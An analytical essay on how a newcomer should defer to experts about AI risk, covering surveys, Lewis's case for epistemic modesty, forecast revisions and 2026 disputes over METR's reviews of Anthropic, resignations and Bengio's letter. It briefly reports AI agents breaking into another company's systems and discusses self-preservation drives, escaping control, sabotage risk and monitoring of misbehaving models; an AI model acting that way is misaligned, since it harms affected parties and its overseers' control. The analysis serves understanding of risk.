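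Field describes two clusters of opinion. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that we can always turn AI off averaged 1.3 among the safety researchers and 2.9 among the academics.

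The clusters are loose, because Field counts two beliefs as linked at a correlation of only 0.25. Many people also held views that don't fit the usual picture of two hostile camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position.

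Many respondents did not know the safety literature. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it best were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

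Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than from rejecting its premises. That may be true of some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.23²). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for this idea, so people can think about the problem without knowing the vocabulary.

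Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, such as an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a news article that did not mention extinction. No passage clearly changed their opinions. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, though the tournament's four months of argument did not change opinions much more.

The sceptics could make a similar complaint about the safety researchers, who were slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts. A newcomer could use these gaps to decide what to ask each side. A machine learning professor who has never heard of instrumental convergence may be right that the risk is small, but he can't have reached that opinion by considering the argument under its usual name and finding a flaw in it.

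Interviews give a better sense of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly.

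They disagreed about how hard this would be. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could have ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognize such an idea in advance. A year later, an AI model refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, which weakened this doubt but didn't remove it, because the model had combined published results.

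Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched progress from close up and seen earlier objections fail. One participant said academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots, and another said skepticism is "like a cultural thing in academia". Skeptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors and that believers are more likely to work at those companies. These explanations could all be true, and none shows who is right about the technology. Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk, so the numbers can't be treated as a poll of the profession.

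### Builders, risk researchers and forecasters

A newcomer who wants to defer to the experts on AI risk therefore has to decide who counts as an expert. She could choose the people who build AI, those who study its dangers, or those who forecast well.

People who build AI systems are worth asking about the next year or two of progress, because they soon find out whether their predictions were right. They have had no such feedback on whether people could control far more capable systems, and their salaries depend on the industry.

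Researchers who study the risks know the arguments best and can say which objections already have answers. But people who find the arguments unconvincing rarely enter the field, so widespread worry among its members is weaker evidence than it looks. Similarly, most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some of them, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed.

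Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence of all. Superforecasters have the best ones, but they earned them on questions that had answers within two years. In the tournament they were no more accurate overall than the specialists, and less accurate on AI. Being good at estimating how often familiar kinds of event happen is little help in forecasting an event that has never happened.

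Combining each group's answers on the subject it knows best can lead to a conclusion that none of the groups would accept, as Ngo warned. For example, a newcomer might take the date of advanced AI from the builders, its likely behaviour from the risk researchers and the chance that governments react in time from the forecasters. She can at least ask each person how their answer would change if another group were right about its own subject.

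Finding faults in all the experts doesn't make a reader's own judgement any better. Gregory Lewis, who has worked on global biological risks, makes this point in an essay that defends a much stronger kind of deference than most people practise. For example, someone who thinks economists are ideologically biased still has to explain why she would be less biased, and economists would still know more economics.

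### Lewis's case for meeting in the middle

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person's beliefs should depend almost entirely on what her epistemic peers and superiors believe. Peers are people about as well informed and reliable as she is on the question. She should count her own opinion as one vote among theirs, however convincing she finds her reasons.

His main example involves two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other everything they consider relevant. Adam still thinks the probability is 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he takes the average:

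(0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6

Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable. An opinion isn't more likely to be right just because it's his own, so he and Beatrice should both move to 0.6 too.

A simplified calculation shows what they gain. Suppose one of them has the correct probability for the evidence they share, but each is equally likely to be right and neither can tell who is. If Adam stays at 0.8, his error is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, so his expected squared error is 0.08. If he moves to 0.6, his error is always 0.2, so his squared error is 0.04. Moving halves his expected squared error, but he gives up the chance of being exactly right.

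Lewis argues that if Adam then adjusted the average a little towards 0.8 because he can see how good his reasons are, he would be counting those reasons twice. They led him to 0.8, which is already in the average.

The newcomer should move further when she disagrees with superiors. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial. The newcomer should therefore believe what the experts agree on and have little confidence in any answer where they are divided, even if she has studied the question for months and one side now seems clearly right to her. Both sides include people who have studied it for years, so one more person with a few months' study hardly changes the balance.

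He gives the example of a student who has just learned in an introductory economics course why a minimum wage must reduce employment, and then discovers that economists are split on the question. They all know the introductory argument, so those who reject its conclusion presumably know something she doesn't. Newcomers to AI safety often come across an argument that seems to settle the matter, in one direction or the other. If well-informed people on the other side have known the argument for years, it probably doesn't settle the matter.

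Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. He separates a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence all things considered, which matches the distinction between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. A researcher can think the experts are wrong, collect evidence against them and publish it, while accepting that she is more likely to be mistaken than they are. Lewis thinks her work is worthwhile because somebody in her position will occasionally be right.

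He also recommends telling other people the first number. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing from Adam and reports only that. If Charlie independently arrives at 0.4 and averages all three figures, he gets 0.6, whereas the average of the three original opinions is about 0.53. Charlie has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when twenty researchers share a source.

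### What an average leaves out

Lewis's rule works best when it is obvious who the experts are, but he admits that it often isn't. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said "no" if asked whether a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful was on its way. Physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said "yes". Knowing to ask the physicists required understanding that the question was about atomic nuclei. Lewis accepts that choosing the experts can require much of the detailed judgement that deference was supposed to replace. He suggests looking for indirect signs, such as whether people who hear from both groups end up siding with one of them.

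A newcomer to AI risk faces the same problem, and the choice of whom to defer to changes the answer about eightfold. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Once she has chosen the people, she still has to choose how to average their estimates. A common alternative to averaging the probabilities is to convert them to odds, multiply the odds and take the square root. For Adam and Beatrice the odds are 4 and about 0.67, which gives a probability of 0.62, almost the same as the ordinary average of 0.6. For the two groups in the institute's follow-up, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the ordinary average is about 10% and the average by odds is about 1.7%. Either could count as meeting in the middle, and a funder might spend very different amounts depending on the choice.

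Probabilities also leave out the reasons behind them. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they can't talk and know only each other's numbers, but the right answer depends on where the numbers came from. If both started at even odds and looked at different, independent evidence, they should multiply their odds. Adam's 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 2 to 3 make 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73. If they looked at the same leaves and read them differently, the midpoint of 0.6 is reasonable. Adam can't tell which case he is in without asking Beatrice why she said 0.4.

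Her reasons might also show that she isn't his peer here. If she says that oaks never keep dead leaves through the winter, and Adam knows that many do, he can give her number less weight because of the mistake. Lewis could reply that in his example the two had already shared all their reasons. In practice people seldom do, particularly when they hold a view because someone else does. A newcomer learns more from five probabilities and the arguments for them than from twenty probabilities alone.

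Deference is also harder to justify when the supposed experts doubt their own expertise. An AI researcher who says "maybe 5%" in a survey may privately think that nobody knows, or may have taken the figure from colleagues. A newcomer who treats it as a precise measurement trusts it more than the researcher does. And if everyone in a young field follows Lewis's advice and averages everyone else's opinion, the field can reach a stable consensus without any member having examined the question.

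Lewis describes his own field, global biological risks, as almost pre-paradigmatic, with few or no peers to consult on some questions. In such cases, he suggests imagining many equally reasonable people looking at the same problem, then asking whether they would agree. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but the imagined people know only what he knows, so the exercise can't supply the information that makes averaging real opinions worthwhile.

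The rule also runs into trouble when applied to itself. Lewis concedes that most philosophers who study disagreement don't share his view, so by his own standard he should give it up. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty, which he calls inelegant. As he says, every theory about how to weigh theories has some version of this problem, but he doesn't allow anyone else an exception for their own disputed views.

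His advice about divided experts survives these objections better than his claim that one's own view is only one vote. In AI safety, a newcomer can rarely identify her peers and doesn't know how far their opinions overlap. But if people who have thought about extinction from AI for years give answers between 0.12% and 20%, she would need an unusually good reason to be confident in a figure close to 0 or 100%. Low confidence means treating her estimate as rough and expecting to revise it, not putting the chance at 50%, which neither group does.

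### Forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon escape human control. That December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the same milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the dates had become only slightly earlier. The group publicly revised its estimates again in November 2026.

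On 5 November METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Previously even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

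Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for saying exactly how wrong their model had been. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than it otherwise would have. Three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. If the chance under a rival model had been 40%, this one observation would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1. They looked for the fault in their own model but reached no firm conclusion about where it lay.

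A forecaster can revise often and still be reliable. If she expects to move her date earlier next month, she should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. The group had moved its dates in both directions within a year. But a reader who adopted its forecast in August and didn't look again would, by mid-November, have been relying on a view the group had dropped.

The new forecast quickly met objections. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR's evidence is about AI research and doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research would soon surpass experts in every other field. People who expect slow progress often think this second step will be the slow one, because AI would need data from outside AI research. Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power for experiments, which could explain part of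 the acceleration.

Tadepalli also distrusted informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up about 40% of their team's staff to avoid going back to an older model. By the same calculation, that implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

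He had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, so he too had changed his mind, but in the opposite direction from most. He also wrote that he hadn't thought nearly enough about whether progress will stall outside AI research to take a side. A newcomer who counted him as an expert on superintelligence would be giving him more authority on that question than he claimed.

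Other commentators took positions between these or further away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply. Unlike the disagreement about extinction, this one can be largely settled by the end of 2028, when it should be fairly clear whether AI has replaced the best human researchers.

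In the weeks after METR's report, many well-known people in AI safety became more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several of them and notes that they belong to a small community. Their new forecasts may all be reactions to the same report, and if so, they add little evidence beyond it. The various methods in the AI Futures Project's update don't provide independent confirmation either, because most of them extend recent trends from the same company.

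Lewis recommends that people who believe they have evidence the experts lack should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. METR could publish only some of its evidence, because Anthropic had redacted the most important part. Outsiders who changed their forecasts therefore had to trust the judgement of four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at the company.

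## Seniority and access to evidence: the 2026 disputes over AI companies' safety judgements

A reader could defer to METR's report and change her forecast because its researchers had seen Anthropic's internal data and she hadn't, even if she didn't think they were cleverer than she was. This reason to defer doesn't depend on skill, so it can favour junior people. If a student has read a confidential report and says it contains a serious mistake, a professor who hasn't read it should give her word a lot of weight.

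Private evidence also affects how much weight an outsider's objection deserves. The newcomer in the earlier example could weigh her own 4-to-1 evidence against a safety researcher's verdict because the two were independent. But if her evidence comes from published papers, an insider has probably read them too and already taken them into account. If he is honest, started from similar assumptions and weighs evidence as well as she does, she should adopt his conclusion, because she would have reached it herself with his evidence. Outsiders could not assume these conditions held in the 2026 disputes over whether AI companies were being careful enough.

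### What METR saw

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, meaning that they act on aims their developers never intended. The company argued that the models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that they were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe if they did.

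Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

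Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a method would probably give a reassuring answer whether the risk was low or high, that answer is weak evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), however senior the people who used the method.

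The two sets of grounds also go out of date at different speeds. If good training had made the July models safe, that would be some reason to expect later models trained the same way to be safe too. But limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as soon as the company builds a more capable model. A reader who remembered only that METR agreed with Anthropic might apply the verdict to the next model, though METR had given her no reason to.

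METR also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring, which is meant to catch misbehaviour by the company's own models, than the public evidence would have supported, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which commented on the public version, had taken a favourable view on the condition that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst. The condition was sensible, but nobody with only the public version could check it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a monitoring failure could help someone evade monitoring. Even so, a company's unpublished evidence is likely to be somewhat less flattering than what it publishes.

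### More access and more redactions

On 5 November METR published two reports based on much fuller access, including internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who had deferred to Anthropic in August because it had the data would have missed this possibility.

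The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contained the estimate that alarmed many forecasters. Despite the redactions, METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on withheld evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, because either could explain the same redactions.

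Full access to the evidence would not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that outsiders shouldn't have to take such interpretations on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to make the difficult scientific judgements themselves. They could then also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. She admits full transparency isn't possible, and the November assessment fell well short of it.

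The suspicion that METR is too friendly with AI companies has some basis. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the companies give it free use of their models.

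Gyges wrote before METR published its criticisms of Anthropic that autumn. Those criticisms show that METR will contradict the company in public, as it had already done in May, when METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected the company to revise the public version. METR also attracts people who are already worried about AI. Josh Engels joined it from Google DeepMind after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* reports that he did so because of the danger of superintelligent AI. METR's staff may therefore lean towards alarm in some judgements and towards leniency in others.

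A lack of criticism in an outside review is harder to interpret than criticism, because the reviewers may have had complaints they didn't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims.

### Who resigned

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation post, which the Turkish news site Harici reproduces, he said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon was not a beginner, but he didn't claim to have led a team, and safety wasn't his job. He was better placed to see how fast the models were improving than to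 judge the safeguards that METR reviewed.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, was more senior and worked on safety. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarizes the essay he published in The Atlantic. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the document OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards, because he thought it made periodic failures inevitable.

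Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment when he resigned in 2024, complaining that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*, 2024). Mrinank Sharma, who was head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic until February 2026, suggested in his resignation letter that the company found it hard to let its values govern its actions (quoted in WSFL, *AI safety shake-up*). A newcomer who wanted to defer to the most senior safety people at these companies would have had to choose between those who left and those who stayed.

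OpenAI answered Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Days earlier, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests. The cancellation supports OpenAI's claim but doesn't address Robinson's complaint about the releases that go ahead. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post, urging the industry to slow down and promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Neither company disputed in its response that the dangers were serious.

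### What a resignation tells an outsider

Large companies will lose some people in protest whatever their private evidence looks like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers, and that each has a 1% chance of resigning publicly this year if its internal evidence is alarming and a 0.2% chance if it is reassuring. A resignation by one particular person, chosen in advance, would favour the alarming possibility by 5 to 1. But the public usually hears only that somebody has resigned. The chance of at least one resignation is almost 100% if the evidence is alarming and about 86% if it is reassuring, so the news favours the alarming possibility by only about 1.2 to 1.

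The number of resignations is more informative. Ten in a year would favour the alarming possibility by more than 3,000 to 1 if all ten people had decided independently, but they probably wouldn't have. Two safety researchers from Google DeepMind announced their departures within days of Coxon's, and Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, says Coxon was the deciding factor for others. People who leave may also have different complaints. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, so it would be a mistake to count him and Coxon as two witnesses to the same claim.

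Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his company shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) doesn't give the shares' value. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. His sincerity matters because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and many of his former colleagues stood to gain. Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he says he alone decided to speak. Hiring the firm has no bearing on whether OpenAI is careless.

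Confidentiality limits the evidence that former employees can give for their claims. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson resigned, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees will have noticed them. Robinson relied partly on incidents that were already public, such as one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Readers can assess those incidents without deferring to him, and they depend on his word mainly for what the company was like between launches.

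Coxon also had access to what his colleagues believed. He wrote that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders can partly check his account of their views, because some of those who stayed have said similar things under their own names.

### Insiders who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the company's models at that time. After Coxon resigned, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He still judged current models to be low-risk. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database,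 reports that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems.

Hubinger's two judgements are consistent. If the risk were one in a thousand this year and averaged about 1.2% a year over the next nine, it would reach 10% over the decade. But an outsider has different reasons to accept each judgement. Hubinger can see internal tests of current models, which supports what he says about them. His employer benefits from that judgement, but METR reached the same one. His estimate for the decade runs against his employer's interest, which makes it more likely to be sincere. But it mostly concerns systems that nobody has built, and he has much less private evidence about those. Specialists disagree widely about extinction, and that disagreement applies to his figure as much as to anyone's.

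In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that people inside the companies had been saying publicly that their private information was alarming, so he thinks METR's findings should have surprised nobody. He has a good case on the pace of progress, because insiders could measure it. But company staff also have reasons to exaggerate how fast their models are improving, and until METR reported, outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were exaggerating.

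Staying in a job is weak evidence of how dangerous someone thinks the work is. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues stayed because of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race would continue and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

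Departures also change what a company's staff appear to believe. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%, the average is 10%. If ten of the more worried researchers leave, the average falls to 7.8%, and if all 20 leave, it falls to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. An outsider who polls the staff before and after the departures should include the people who left in the second poll.

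### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave their companies, as Coxon had done. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argues that safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

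Bengio's letter doesn't depend on private evidence. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and that this is a real reason to stay. He also says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his life's work was harmless. Few people in AI were more senior, so his account shows that seniority can give someone more to lose by changing his mind. He also has an interest in his current view, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and tells his readers that it needs people like them.

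Amodei argues for working at a leading company because it can show the rest of the industry how to build AI responsibly, which he says works much better from the front. A critic, Nathan Calvin, had pointed to Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and to its dropping of a promise to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. In a long reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the change to the promise as necessary for flexibility and lists sacrifices the company has made. For example, it had a powerful class of models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking, and so probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

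Whether someone should leave the company depends partly on who would replace her. Leaving could make the company more dangerous if her successor would care less about safety, or if she is one of the few people who would tell METR about a problem. If her main effect is to reassure colleagues and the public, staying could make it more dangerous. Someone on the monitoring team and someone who makes models more capable could reasonably reach opposite decisions even if they agree on how great the danger is.

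The disputes are partly about how much risk is acceptable, which private evidence can't resolve. Coxon could accept everything METR wrote about the July models and still object to the race. Robinson and OpenAI agree that releases sometimes go wrong, but he wants the company to run more like a nuclear power plant. Bengio writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, while Amodei is willing to keep building at the frontier. If an employee with access to internal data says that a project has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and is worth it, an outsider has some reason to defer to her estimate of the risk but not to her judgement that it is worth taking, especially if she owns shares.
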